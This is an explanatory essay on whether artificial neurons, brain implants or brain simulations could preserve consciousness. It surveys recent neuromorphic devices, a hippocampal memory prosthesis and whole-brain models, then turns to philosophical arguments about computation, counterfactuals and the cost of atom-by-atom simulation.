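Until recently, most artificial neurons worked at 0.5 volts or more, while a biological spike is between 70 and 130 millivolts. Fu, Gao and colleagues built one that works in the biological range and described it in *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* (2025). Its main component is a memristor in which silver forms a thin thread between two electrodes. Silver builds up in the thread while some of it drifts away, much as charge builds up on a membrane and leaks out. When the thread is complete, the device suddenly conducts.

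Fu and colleagues lowered the voltage needed for this by adding protein wires from a bacterium. In 1,000 consecutive tests, a memristor switched on at about 60 millivolts and 1.76 nanoamps, with little variation. Its resistance before switching was about 200 megaohms, within the normal range for a cell membrane. But the thread breaks only when the input stops, whereas sodium channels close by themselves at the peak of a spike. The researchers therefore had to add a resistor and a capacitor to make the device fire repeatedly.

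Jun Yao, who led the work, told UMass Amherst that earlier artificial neurons used 10 times the voltage and 100 times the power. The team also added sensors so that sodium and dopamine could alter the device's firing. Refractor reports that the team connected the device to beating human heart cells and that it detected changes in their activity. Heart cells produce electrical pulses, but they aren't neurons, and the device only read their signals in this test.

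Printed artificial neurons from Northwestern University have the opposite limitation, because the experimenters used them only to send signals. The devices are made of graphene and molybdenum disulphide flakes on flexible plastic, and they can produce single spikes, steady firing or bursts. *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells*, published by the university, describes how researchers applied these signals to slices of mouse cerebellum in work announced in April 2026. The spikes had about the same duration and timing as natural ones, and they reliably activated living neurons. Mark Hersam, who led the team, says that earlier organic devices were too slow and metal-oxide devices too fast. However, neurons respond to many kinds of electrical pulse, so the experiment tests whether the signal can trigger a cell, not whether the device would fire at the right moment.

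In *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex*, Midya, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built another silver-based device and compared its firing patterns with recordings from neurons in awake monkeys. The neurons were in areas involved in seeing motion, planning a reach and preparing a movement. By adjusting the voltage, resistance and capacitance, they could make the same kind of device fire regularly, irregularly or in bursts.

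The comparison used two measures of irregularity. One is the standard deviation of the gaps between spikes, divided by the average gap. The other is the difference between each gap and the next, divided by the average of the two and averaged over the whole recording. For gaps of 10, 30, 10 and 30 milliseconds, the measures are 0.5 and 1. The device's range of values covered all the neurons from the motion-vision and movement-preparation areas, and about 70% of those from the reach-planning area.

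This is a good match for the style of a neuron's firing, but gaps of 30, 10, 30 and 10 milliseconds give the same two values even though the spikes come at different times, so a device that passed this test could still send the wrong signals. The actual device also needed between about 0.6 and 3 volts, so it lacked the low-voltage advantages of the one Fu and colleagues built.

USC Viterbi's *Artificial neurons developed by USC team replicate biological function* claims that a related device physically embodies a neuron's dynamics, whereas earlier chips only simulated them. People who think organisation must be physically built should welcome such devices, since something in the hardware does build up and disperse. But in the device that Midya and colleagues tested, silver clusters move through silicon oxide and no sodium or potassium crosses a membrane, so it would fail Brinz's criteria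 for duplicating a brain, however well it fired.

### A memory implant with a neuron model inside

One experimental implant for people relies on a program to predict what neurons will do. In the hippocampus, signals pass from an area called CA3 to another called CA1, and the pattern of spikes in CA1 seems to help the brain store a memory. Theodore Berger, Robert Hampson and their colleagues developed a system that works as follows:

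1. Electrodes record the spikes of individual neurons in CA3 and CA1 while a patient does a memory task.
2. A program learns to predict the spikes in CA1 from those in CA3.
3. Electrodes stimulate CA1 with pulses in the predicted pattern while the patient is trying to remember something new.

For each CA1 neuron, the program adds up the effects of recent CA3 spikes, the after-effects of the neuron's own earlier spikes and random noise. If the total passes a threshold, the program predicts a spike. The researchers estimate the size of each effect from the recordings and don't model the cells' membranes. According to *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* (2017), models of this kind describe how spikes in one area become spikes in another and can run fast enough to stimulate the brain in real time.

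In 2018, Hampson and colleagues reported a trial with epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. Each patient saw an image and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Stimulation based on the model improved performance by 37%. It also improved patients' memory of the images by about 35% in a later recognition test.

A 2024 follow-up with 14 patients used fixed stimulation patterns meant to help people remember particular kinds of image, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed noticeably in about 22% of cases, sometimes for the worse. Among patients with poor memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the figure was nearly 40%.

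This neural implant contains a neuron model, so it is a real example of the digital chip with transducers, but it doesn't replace CA1. The patient's own CA1 neurons are still alive and receiving their usual signals, and each pulse affects many cells near the electrode. A better memory shows that the calculated pattern was useful to the brain, but that pattern could still be quite different from the one the neurons would have produced.

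### Why a cochlear implant doesn't settle the question

More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which are much more successful than any memory implant. A microphone picks up sound, a processor divides it into frequency bands, and up to about two dozen electrodes stimulate the auditory nerve. The implant partly replaces the function of the ear's hair cells, which normally turn vibrations into nerve signals. People who were deaf can use it to hear speech, often well enough to use a telephone.

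Such an implant shows that artificial signals can lead to real experiences. But hair cells are in the ear, and the brain that receives the signals is still alive, so Chalmers, Searle and Seth would all expect the patient to hear. Retinal implants similarly send signals to surviving cells in the visual system. Deep brain stimulators, which treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease, act inside the brain, but they change the activity of living circuits rather than perform a neuron's role in them.

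A more informative implant would replace neurons whose own activity is part of an experience, perhaps a large part of the visual cortex. If the patient went blind, the device would have failed to reproduce something that affects behaviour. If the patient described everything normally, we would learn only that the device had passed on the right signals, as in Chalmers's imaginary operation.

### How complicated is one neuron?

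In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London published an estimate of how complex a neuron's computation is. They started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. The model divides the cell's branches into many compartments and uses Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations for the ion channels in each. The researchers fed the model random patterns of synaptic input, then trained artificial neural networks to predict its output from the same inputs, to the nearest millisecond.

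A network needed between five and eight layers to imitate the detailed neuron model well. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which pass current only when transmitter is present and the local voltage is already raised. Inputs that arrive close together on the same branch can therefore have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread over the cell. When the researchers removed these receptors from the detailed model, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

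The result counts against replacing a cortical neuron with a simple integrate-and-fire unit, which adds up its inputs regardless of where they arrive. It is encouraging for software neurons in general, because a network of manageable size could predict the detailed model's spikes. But the detailed model was also a simulation that left out learning, the surrounding glia and the chemistry that keeps a cell alive, so a perfect copy of it would omit them too.

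The network also computes its output differently from the neuron. Its layers don't correspond to particular dendrites, and nothing in it plays the role of a single NMDA receptor. This difference doesn't matter if neurons are the right level at which to describe the brain's organisation, as Chalmers suspects. But if the interactions inside dendrites are part of that organisation, the network could match every spike without being a functional isomorph of the cell.

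### Whole brains in software

Some researchers have simulated an entire brain by simplifying the neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. They took the connections from a map of a real fly's brain that other researchers had made with electron microscopes. Each simulated neuron follows the leaky integrate-and-fire equation. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used the transmitter that the first cell probably releases to determine whether the connection excites or inhibits the next cell.

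When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube. The model also predicted which other neurons would trigger feeding movements, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions. Because the model gives every neuron the same threshold and time constant, its success suggests that the wiring alone explains a good deal about simple behaviour.

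But the model doesn't include hunger, which changes how a fly responds to sugar. It also leaves out learning, the shapes of the neurons, the direct electrical connections between them and the hormone-like chemicals that act over long distances. None of its neurons fires without outside stimulation, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. Godfrey-Smith thinks the rhythms of this activity, among other things, may matter for experience.

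In November 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers announced a simulation of the mouse cortex with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions. It represents the neurons' branches as well as their cell bodies, but the researchers based its connections on data about mouse brains in general, not on a complete map of one mouse's brain. The model lacks the changes in synapses that allow a mouse to learn, the chemicals that alter the state of the whole brain, and most of the sensory input that a real cortex receives.

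The supercomputer Fugaku needed about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* reports that in 2008 a supercomputer took over an hour to simulate one second of a network with 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses. The two networks were different, but the improvement is clearly large. Even so, a simulation that runs about 32 times slower than real time is too slow to exchange signals with a living brain.

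Size is a poor guide to a simulation's accuracy. The mouse simulation has about 80 times as many neurons as the fly model, but researchers have tested more specific predictions of behaviour with the fly model. Adding detail would not be enough to make a simulation accurate, because each new process requires measurements from real cells, and the computation required rises steeply as the detail approaches single atoms. Neither project tried to copy a particular animal's mind, and neither is a fair test of whether such a copy is possible.

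### What would count as equivalent?

The table compares what each device or model has reproduced. A dash means that the work described here didn't demonstrate the property.

| Device or model | Spikes | Voltage | Transmitters | Lasting change with use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A silicon neuron* | Similar pattern to a cortical cell | About 1 V | – | – |
| Abu-Hassan and colleagues | 29–71% coincidence with living cells | Up to 1.8 V | – | – |
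| Keene and colleagues | – | – | Detects dopamine | Yes |
| NTU Singapore | – | – | Detects and releases dopamine | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues | Repeated, at biological rates | About 0.1 V | Detects dopamine | – |
| Midya and colleagues | Similar irregularity to monkey neurons | About 0.6–3 V | – | – |
| Northwestern University | Similar timing and duration | – | – | – |
| Memory implant | Predicted from recordings | Pulses from electrodes | – | – |
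| Network trained on a cortical cell model | Close match to the model | Number only | Number only | – |
| Fruit fly brain model | Predicts some feeding behaviour | Number only | Number only | – |
| Mouse cortex simulation | Simulated in detailed cells | Number only | Number only | – |

No row covers every column. Combining the best entry from each column might not work either, because the sensor that detects dopamine may be too slow for the circuit that produces the spikes.

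Chalmers requires a replacement to match a neuron only to within the neuron's own noise. To apply this standard, engineers would give the living cell the same input many times and measure how much its responses vary. If two responses of the breathing neuron to the same current had a spike coincidence of 75%, the circuit's best score of 71% would nearly meet the standard. It would fall well short if the neuron's responses coincided by 95%. Engineers would also have to compare long-run averages to catch the small, accumulating errors that Godfrey-Smith describes.

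It is harder to say how wide a range of conditions the test should cover. The solid-state circuit made its largest errors when the injected current pushed the cell's voltage lower than it had gone in the recording used to choose the settings. *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* gives a similar warning about an experiment with lampreys, eel-like fish. Researchers used living nervous tissue from a lamprey to control a small robot. Once they had equations for how the tissue turned inputs into outputs, they could replace it with hardware that followed the equations. But equations that fit the training conditions may fail under other conditions that the living tissue could have handled.

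A test of a replacement for a neuron in a person's brain would have to cover sleep, fever, exercise, common drugs and a shortage of oxygen. It would have to deliver inputs through all the neuron's synapses, in the combinations that occur in life, and measure transmitters and other chemicals as well as spikes. It would also have to last long enough for the cell to learn, which could take months. Engineers would then have to put the replacement into a living circuit and check that the circuit stayed within its normal range, since small errors in one cell can change the inputs it gets from others.

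Medical devices can be useful long before they reach this standard. *Connecting the Brain to Itself through an Emulation* proposes that a useful link between a brain and a simulation could rely on spike counts over 50 to 100 milliseconds. Such a link would not distinguish a spike at the start of that period from one at the end, although a neuron with a 20-millisecond time constant would respond to them very differently. Spike counts might be enough to restore a patient's memory or movement, but Chalmers's surgeon would need a much closer match for every neuron in the series.

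## Whether computation is a physical fact or an interpretation

Engineers can measure how closely a program's output matches a neuron's, but computational functionalism requires more than a match. It holds that a program would be conscious because of what it computes, so there must be a fact about what it computes. If that depended on how someone interpreted the machine, so would whether the machine was in pain, but pain doesn't depend on how someone describes it.

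### A rock that runs a program

The philosopher Hilary Putnam did more than almost anyone to establish computational functionalism in the 1960s. But in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, he turned against it, arguing that any ordinary object can count as running any simple program.

Suppose a machine has two states, A and B. It changes state when it receives a 1 and stays in the same state when it receives a 0. If it starts in A and receives a 1 every minute, it goes A, B, A, B. Now suppose someone puts a rock in the sun, taps it once a minute, counts each tap as a 1, and writes down the rock's temperature.

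| Time | Temperature of the rock | State of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 20.0 °C | A |
| 12:01 | 20.1 °C | B |
| 12:02 | 20.2 °C | A |
| 12:03 | 20.3 °C | B |

If "A" means "at 20.0 or 20.2 degrees" and "B" means "at 20.1 or 20.3 degrees", the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. A brain simulation has vastly more states, but the same method works if the list of definitions is long enough. Putnam concluded that functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, since having a certain inner organisation would amount to no more than behaving as if you had it. Searle similarly objected in the 1990s that physical facts don't determine which symbols a machine is using, because the same physical states fit incompatible readings.

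J. Mark Bishop later extended Putnam's argument into one he calls "Dancing with Pixies", which Bishop and Nasuto (2026) restate in *From Maps to Metabolism*. If the right computation is enough for consciousness, and rocks perform every computation, then rocks are conscious, and so are clouds, rivers and the economy. Bishop concludes that computation isn't enough for consciousness.

### What the rock would have done

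The standard reply, which Chalmers developed in the 1990s, is that the definitions fit only what actually happened. If nobody had tapped the rock after 12:01, the machine would have received a 0 and stayed in B, but the rock would still have warmed to 20.2 degrees, which counts as A. The rock therefore fails Chalmers's requirement about counterfactuals, which is that a system must be one that would also have responded correctly to inputs it didn't receive. Computers meet this requirement, and as *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* points out, they would be useless as tools if they didn't.

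Counterfactuals may not be quite enough. Suppose that each tap leaves a scratch, and call the rock A when it has an even number of scratches and B when it has an odd number. The rock then follows the machine's rules for every possible series of taps. But nothing the rock does depends on whether the number is even, so only the person counting the scratches distinguishes A from B. Kanai and Ma exclude such cases by requiring that the states be the system's own, meaning that each state must affect how the system responds when disturbed. A lamp with a push-button passes, because whether it is on or off affects what the next push does. Shiller's enbrainment, which requires specific hardware for each main part of the algorithm, would also exclude the rock.

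Real circuits raise a different problem, because the same circuit can be read as computing different functions. Bishop and Nasuto describe a gate whose output is 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the same gate computes OR, because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. Both readings hold for every possible input, including counterfactual ones. Bishop and Nasuto concede that larger circuits allow fewer consistent readings, but they maintain that what a circuit computes always depends partly on how an observer interprets it.

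A functionalist doesn't have to choose between AND and OR, because on both readings one of the four combinations of inputs gives a different output from the other three, whatever anyone calls the voltages. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a companion to their paper on simulation, Ma and Kanai (2026) propose that only properties that survive every such renaming could matter to consciousness. They compare these properties to the angles of a triangle on a graph, which stay the same if someone swaps the axes. On this view, if a simulated brain were conscious, it would be because of how its states affect one another, not because its symbols stand for neurons.

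### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the trouble starts earlier. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that nothing computes at all unless a conscious being interprets it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Physical quantities in brains and machines vary continuously. A voltage can be 2.0, 2.1 or anything in between.
2. A computation uses a limited set of symbols, such as 0 and 1, so someone who treats a machine as computing has to count a whole range of voltages as the same symbol.
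3. Physics doesn't do this for them. A transistor may settle at 5 volts by itself, but that only makes it stable and doesn't make it a "1".
4. Sorting physical states into symbols takes an agent with concepts, and concepts come from experience.
5. Computation therefore presupposes a conscious agent, so it can't be what produces one.

Lerchner calls the sorting "alphabetization" and the agent a "mapmaker". Functionalists usually suppose that physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. Lerchner thinks the order is physics, consciousness, concepts and then computation.

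To support the third step, he imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. One person could read the series as a melody, another as the same melody backwards and a third as stock prices, and nothing about the voltages makes one reading more correct than the others. For the fourth step, he says that people form the concept *red* by seeing many red things and extracting what those experiences have in common. He thinks that when a program sorts images into clusters, each cluster is only a dense region in a space of numbers unless somebody has experienced red.

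Lerchner also argues that a logic gate switches because a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts, and that it would switch even if the symbols referred to nothing. This is true, but a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner would answer that in a brain the experience is part of the physical process. A functionalist can say the same about a machine, as long as the experience depends on the machine's physical organisation and not on what its symbols mean.

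### Can a way of sorting voltages be wrong?

Ma and Kanai offer the most detailed criticism, though they accept much of the argument. They agree that symbols are up to the interpreter, and that any theory that ties consciousness to symbols fails. But they think Lerchner confuses naming a state with identifying it by what it does.

Suppose a transistor switches on at 2 volts. One engineer calls the higher range "1" and another calls it "0", and they make the same predictions. A third engineer groups 1.5 volts with 2.5 volts, and so wrongly predicts that the circuit will respond to both in the same way. This grouping is mistaken in a way that a name can't be, because which voltages are equivalent depends on how the circuit responds to them. The melody example involves only a single series of voltages, without any facts about what the device would do if someone changed one of them.

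Lerchner anticipates this reply. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini had already argued that a machine's own organisation fixes which of its states count as digits, and Lerchner answers that this hides the mapmaker without removing the need for one. He says that anyone who identifies a physical state as a "readout" or a "hidden state" has already classified it. Ma and Kanai respond that people have to choose how to describe a system, but that their descriptions don't create the causes they describe.

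Bishop and Nasuto agree with Lerchner. They argue that even natural selection can't determine what a brain computes, since it favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, and each of those mechanisms fits several computational descriptions. They add that if two physically different systems perform the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type, and someone has to decide which systems belong to it. But this last argument would also make mass depend on interpretation, since different materials can share the same mass. A block of wood and a block of iron can both have a mass of one kilogram whether or not anyone interprets them that way.

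Lerchner's fourth step also has a problem. To avoid making the mapmaker a little reader inside the head, he says it is the whole living organism, whose metabolism filters a continuous environment into discrete states without anybody choosing the boundaries. But then at least one purely physical process sorts things into discrete states. If he adds that this counts only because the organism has experiences, he is assuming what the argument was meant to show. Bishop and Nasuto mention a critic, Seraphina, who accuses Lerchner of circularity, and they reply with Ganesh's argument that the other side is circular. Ganesh argues that nobody has ever observed that a computer is conscious, and that those who count one as conscious infer it from functionalism. That is a fair point about the evidence for functionalism, but it doesn't repair Lerchner's argument.

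Lerchner has better answers to two popular objections. The first is that consciousness will emerge from a complicated enough program, as wetness emerges from water molecules. He replies that wetness comes from what the molecules physically do, and that making a description more complicated doesn't turn it into the thing it describes. The second is that a program needs only a body with sensors and motors to be conscious. He compares this to connecting a weather model to live instruments, which gives the model better data but doesn't turn it into weather. Both answers count against the claim that complexity or a body would be enough by itself, but not against the view that the machine's own physical organisation matters.

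Ma and Kanai's defence of computation as a physical fact also does not establish that a simulated brain is one. Their argument covers the behaviour of transistors and memory registers. A simulated neuron is several steps removed from these, since its voltage is only an encoded number. They discuss a similar case, a program whose variables represent beliefs, and leave open whether such variables are real divisions in the machine or a convenience for the modeller. They think researchers could investigate this by checking whether describing the machine in terms of these variables captures the effects of disturbing it better than other descriptions do.

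### Which implants could Lerchner accept?

Lerchner allows in his abstract that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, but never because of its program. His view is close to Searle's.

He rejects Chalmers's replacement argument because a chip that copies only a neuron's firing leaves out its metabolism and its chemical links to the rest of the body. He compares such a chip to a mechanical heart, which pumps blood but doesn't release a real heart's hormones. He thinks analogue parts wouldn't make the chip's computation any more relevant, because analogue computation also needs a mapmaker. But an implant that reproduced the right physical processes could preserve experience, whatever it was made of.

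Lerchner says that we can assess whether an AI is conscious without a complete theory of consciousness, but a surgeon couldn't use his argument to choose an implant. It rules out only one reason for thinking that a device is conscious. Every digital chip is also a physical object, and to know whether its physical processes are the right kind for consciousness, we would need at least part of the theory he hopes to do without.

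Bishop and Nasuto set a stricter condition. They think meaning and experience depend on a whole organism that maintains itself and has something at stake. Nasuto was part of a team that used living rat neurons, grown on an array of electrodes, to control a small robot. The robot showed no sign of agency, which they take as evidence that living tissue isn't enough outside a whole organism. This evidence is weak because a cultured network differs from a rat's brain in many other ways. Still, on their view, an implant in a living patient would be more likely to preserve meaning and experience than a brain made entirely of implants.

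### Klara and Olympia

The counterfactual reply to Putnam raises a problem that *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* attributes to the philosopher Colin Klein. The reply makes computation depend on what could have happened, but whether someone is conscious presumably depends only on what does happen.

In 1989, Tim Maudlin turned this tension into an argument, which *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) summarises. In it, a machine called Klara performs whatever computation is supposed to produce consciousness, and another machine, Olympia, replays a recording of Klara's activity. Olympia seems too simple to be conscious, and a functionalist can explain this by pointing out that it would do the same thing whatever its input.

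Maudlin then attaches spare copies of Klara to Olympia. If any step differed from the recording, a copy would take over and finish the computation correctly. No step does differ, so the copies never move. The machine gets all the counterfactuals right only when the copies are connected. A functionalist who requires counterfactuals therefore seems to think that connecting or disconnecting machinery that never runs could switch consciousness on and off. Maudlin assumes that consciousness depends on physical activity, which is the same either way, and concludes that computationalism is incompatible with materialism.

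Klein objects that Olympia resembles an oracle machine rather than an ordinary computer. An oracle machine receives some of its answers ready-made, so a functionalist can deny that Olympia performs the kind of computation that matters. This seems reasonable for Olympia, whose parts follow a recording, but it would be harder to say of a system whose original parts still carried out every step.

### Replaying a brain to itself

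Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum moved the recording into the brain. In their thought experiment, which Gidon, Aru and Larkum published in 2022 as *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, a woman presses a button when she sees a green light, while researchers record every spike in her brain. They then manipulate her brain in three steps:

1. They play the recording back into the same neurons through electrodes that override all other influences. She presses the button again, because the neurons that control her hand fire too.
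2. They block all the synapses in her brain, so that its neurons can't affect one another, and play the recording again.
3. They cut out her visual cortex, keep it alive and play the recording to both pieces. They could keep cutting until her neurons were scattered across the world.

Every neuron fires exactly as it did when she saw the light. If you think that firing alone causes experience, you have to accept that a scattered brain could see green. A functionalist can reject the argument at its first step, because the neurons no longer make one another fire. The replay keeps the living tissue but removes the causes and effects between neurons, which Pylyshyn's chips preserved when they replaced the tissue.

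Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, found a version in which the causes and effects remain. They simulated a visual system with five cortical neurons, whose voltages follow Hodgkin–Huxley-type equations. The neurons form a ring, and each receives signals from the three before it. Two input nodes represent the relay between the eyes and the cortex. Green light turns on both nodes and makes all five neurons fire. Red or blue light turns on only one node and makes a single neuron fire.

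The researchers recorded the five voltages under green light and replayed them with a simulated voltage clamp. A voltage clamp is a common laboratory device that measures a cell's voltage and injects whatever current is needed to bring it to a target.

| Light | Clamp | Neurons that fire | Current from the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | All five | None |
| Red | Off | One | None |
| None | On | All five | Replaces the input from both nodes |
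| Red | On | All five | Replaces the input from one node |
| Green | On | All five | None |

When the light is green and the clamp is on, the voltages already match the recording, so the clamp has nothing to correct. The neurons make one another fire just as they would if it were off. But with the clamp on, they would have fired the same way under red light or in the dark. The clamp removes the differences in how the neurons would have responded to other light, without changing anything that actually happens. Gidon and colleagues call it a "counterfactual eraser".

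They use the five simulated neurons to stand in for whatever computation a functionalist believes is sufficient for an experience, and don't think the five neurons are themselves conscious. If the experience of green depends on that computation, and the computation depends on the counterfactuals, then switching on the clamp changes or abolishes the experience. Yet the clamp does nothing to the brain, so it is hard to see how it could make someone stop seeing green.

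The simulation shows that a clamp can stay idle in such a network, but the rest of the argument is philosophical. In a living brain, a clamp would almost never be idle, because neurons are noisy and it would constantly have to cancel the present noise and restore the recorded noise. That may not help a functionalist much, because someone could attach the same kind of monitor to a noise-free program.

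Gidon and colleagues compare their clamp with a device in a thought experiment by Harry Frankfurt. Jones is about to do something wrong, and a hidden device in his brain will make him do it if he changes his mind. He doesn't change his mind, so the device stays idle. Frankfurt thought Jones was still responsible, although he couldn't have done otherwise. If an idle device makes no difference to responsibility, it may seem odd for one to make a difference to experience.

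### How can a functionalist answer?

One option is to accept the result. Ma and Kanai's conditions favor this option, since they exclude systems whose response to disturbance has collapsed because of an external clamp. The clamp is a real physical device, and connecting it changes what the brain can do, just as a locked door changes what you can do even if you never try the handle. Integrated information theory has a similar implication, because Φ depends on how a system's parts could respond as well as on what they are doing.

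But this is hard to reconcile with Chalmers's dancing qualia argument. Someone could switch the clamp on and off while the woman watched the green light, and her experience would come and go while she kept reporting steady green. Chalmers finds such a mismatch incredible when a silicon circuit causes it. A functionalist could reply that the clamp also removes her thoughts and judgements, since they too depend on functional organisation, so nobody is left to be mistaken. That reply is consistent, but it implies that an idle device can eliminate a whole mind.

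The clamp doesn't seem to remove the counterfactuals that matter. A glass wrapped in thick padding won't break if you drop it, but it is still fragile, because fragility is a property of the glass itself. Similarly, each neuron is still disposed to respond to its inputs as before, and the clamp would only stop the response from showing. So when the light is green, the woman sees green as usual. The clamp affects her experience only if it injects current and takes over from her neurons. By the same reasoning, Olympia isn't conscious whether or not the spare copies are connected, because its parts follow a recording instead of one another.

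Gidon and colleagues would object that the functional organisation *has* changed, as anyone can check by showing the woman a red light. They argue that the clamp has become part of the computation, even though it looks external. They are right about her brain and the clamp taken together, but her brain alone has the same organisation as before. To give the padding reply, a functionalist needs a fact about which system's computation counts. Ma and Kanai say they have no rule for drawing the boundary. They think evidence can show that a boundary is badly chosen, but all the evidence here is compatible with both boundaries. Integrated information theory's exclusion rule could settle the matter, though few functionalists would want to adopt it.

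Gidon and colleagues suggest that experience depends instead on "natural" counterfactuals, such as how brain tissue would respond to a change in temperature, pressure or acidity. A chip that matched a neuron under normal conditions would respond differently to such changes. They say that nobody can erase natural counterfactuals without changing the brain's structure or dynamics. But if natural counterfactuals survive while an idle clamp is attached, they do so because they belong to the tissue. A functionalist can say the same about a neuron's disposition to respond to its inputs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer natural counterfactuals.

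The padding reply is easier to use in defence of an implant than of a program. A chip that replaces a neuron has its own dispositions to respond to neighbouring neurons, whatever is attached to it. A software neuron's stored voltage does nothing until the processor reads it, so the disposition to respond belongs to the computer and its program together. Anyone who defends the simulation this way has to count the processor as part of the simulated brain. They then have to explain why the clamp, which can also determine what every neuron does next, is not part of the living brain.

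## Simulating a brain atom by atom

Critics of software neurons usually point to something the software leaves out, such as the nitric oxide that drifts between cells or the slow rhythms that spread across the brain. An atom-by-atom simulation would include every molecule of the gas, and its simulated ions would produce the rhythms by moving back and forth as real ones do. Someone who still believes the simulation would feel nothing can't attribute that to a missing detail, so they have to argue that consciousness needs physical processes that the computer represents but doesn't contain.

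### Two claims about simulated brains

People who say a simulated brain would be conscious may mean either of two claims, which the blogger Euan McLean distinguishes in *Two flavors of computational functionalism*. The *theoretical* claim is that a simulation with perfect physics, down to the atoms, would have the same conscious experience as the brain. The *practical* claim is that the same is true of a coarser simulation running in real time on an ordinary computer small enough to fit on the Earth's surface.

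McLean thinks the practical claim matters more. Anyone who hopes to upload a mind needs it to be true, because nobody will be able to simulate a brain atom by atom. Chalmers's replacement argument also supports only the practical claim, since a chip that simulated every molecule in a neuron wouldn't fit in a skull. A radio link to a bigger computer wouldn't help much. McLean considers a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure that collects a star's energy, but signals would take minutes to travel there and back.

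Mark O'Brien gives a simple argument for the theoretical claim, which the philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2014) discusses. He assumes that naturalism is true, meaning that nothing about the mind is supernatural, and that a computer can simulate any physical process as precisely as we like. If both assumptions hold, a computer could reproduce everything that goes on in your brain, including whatever makes you say that you are conscious.

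The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the assumption about computers, because he thinks consciousness depends on physics that no computer can calculate. But someone can accept both assumptions and still reject the conclusion. Searle thought it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain's operations, and equally obvious that running the program wouldn't by itself produce a mind. Naturalism implies that consciousness depends on natural properties of the brain, but it doesn't determine which ones, and a simulation has only some of them.

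### Can a simpler model be enough?

McLean argues against the practical claim in *Is the mind a program?* (2024). He thinks a simplified description of the brain would have to meet three conditions:

1. It is simple enough for a computer on Earth to run.
2. It is causally closed, which means that its present state is enough to predict its next state without any lower-level details.
3. It captures everything about the brain's experience.

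For example, if the description lists only which neurons are firing, that list must be enough to work out which will fire next, apart from the effects of new sensory input.

The first two conditions are hard to meet together. McLean draws on Cao's account of ATP, the cell's fuel, to count four ways changes in its concentration could affect a neuron's firing. A modeller can add ATP to the description, but its movement depends on temperature, electric fields and ion channels, so the modeller has to add those too. McLean expects this to continue until the program is too big to run. He compares natural selection to an impatient programmer who adds a feature by slipping lines into existing code instead of writing a separate module.

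Several readers of McLean's post replied that causal closure is too strict a requirement. Charlie Steiner pointed out that his laptop doesn't have it, because a wiring fault affects what it does and no description of its software would include the wiring. McLean accepts that closure comes in degrees, but thinks brains have less of it than people expect.

Seth Herd, who worked in computational neuroscience for 23 years, argued that if consciousness needed every one of these interactions, a magnetic field or a change in the body's salts would knock us out. MRI scanners expose patients to a field about 30,000 times as strong as the Earth's, and the patients stay awake. McLean responds to such doubts by arguing that so many mechanisms are possible that at least one probably matters. That may be right, but it supports adding the mechanisms that turn out to matter rather than simulating every atom.

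Steven Byrnes imagines that his building manager tosses a coin to decide whether to set the thermostat to 20 or 20.1 degrees. The tiny difference alters when a few of his synapses release transmitter, and the effects grow until he is thinking about something else. He would have the same mind either way. Byrnes concludes that a simulation has to reproduce what his brain does reliably, such as keeping his memories and pursuing his goals, but not his exact train of thought.

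McLean replied that he was arguing only against the claim that the simulation would have the *same* experience as the brain, and that whether it would have any experience was a separate question. This makes his conclusion much weaker. A practical program might still be conscious and recognisably like you, even if none could predict your next hour.

His argument is stronger if neurons use information in small-scale events, because leaving that information out will change what the brain can do. If the events are only noise, a program can replace them with another random process that has the same odds. Another reader, Nate Showell, mentioned that people can sometimes see a single photon, which changes the shape of a single molecule in the eye. This shows that one molecule can affect experience, but the cell containing that molecule amplifies the change into an electrical signal, so a model could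 record the photon's arrival without tracking the cell's other molecules.

### The cost of simulating every atom

A brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and is mostly water. Since 18 grams of water contain about 6 × 10²³ molecules of three atoms each, a brain has roughly 10²⁶ atoms. A program that simulates them has to calculate the force on each atom, move the atom slightly and repeat. Each step must cover a very short time because a hydrogen atom attached to an oxygen atom vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). With one-femtosecond steps, the program takes about ten steps per vibration.

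Suppose that each atom takes 100 operations per step. This is optimistic, since an atom in water has about 400 others within a nanometre, and the program has to consider the forces from many of them. One simulated second then takes

10²⁶ atoms × 10¹⁵ steps × 100 operations = 10⁴³ operations.

A supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second would need 10²⁵ seconds, or about 23 million times the age of the universe. The same assumptions give these figures for smaller targets:

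| Target | Atoms | Operations for one simulated second | Time at 10¹⁸ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion-atom stretch of DNA | 10⁹ | 10²⁶ | About 3 years |
| One neuron | 10¹⁵ | 10³² | About 3 million years |
| A whole brain | 10²⁶ | 10⁴³ | About 3 × 10¹⁷ years |

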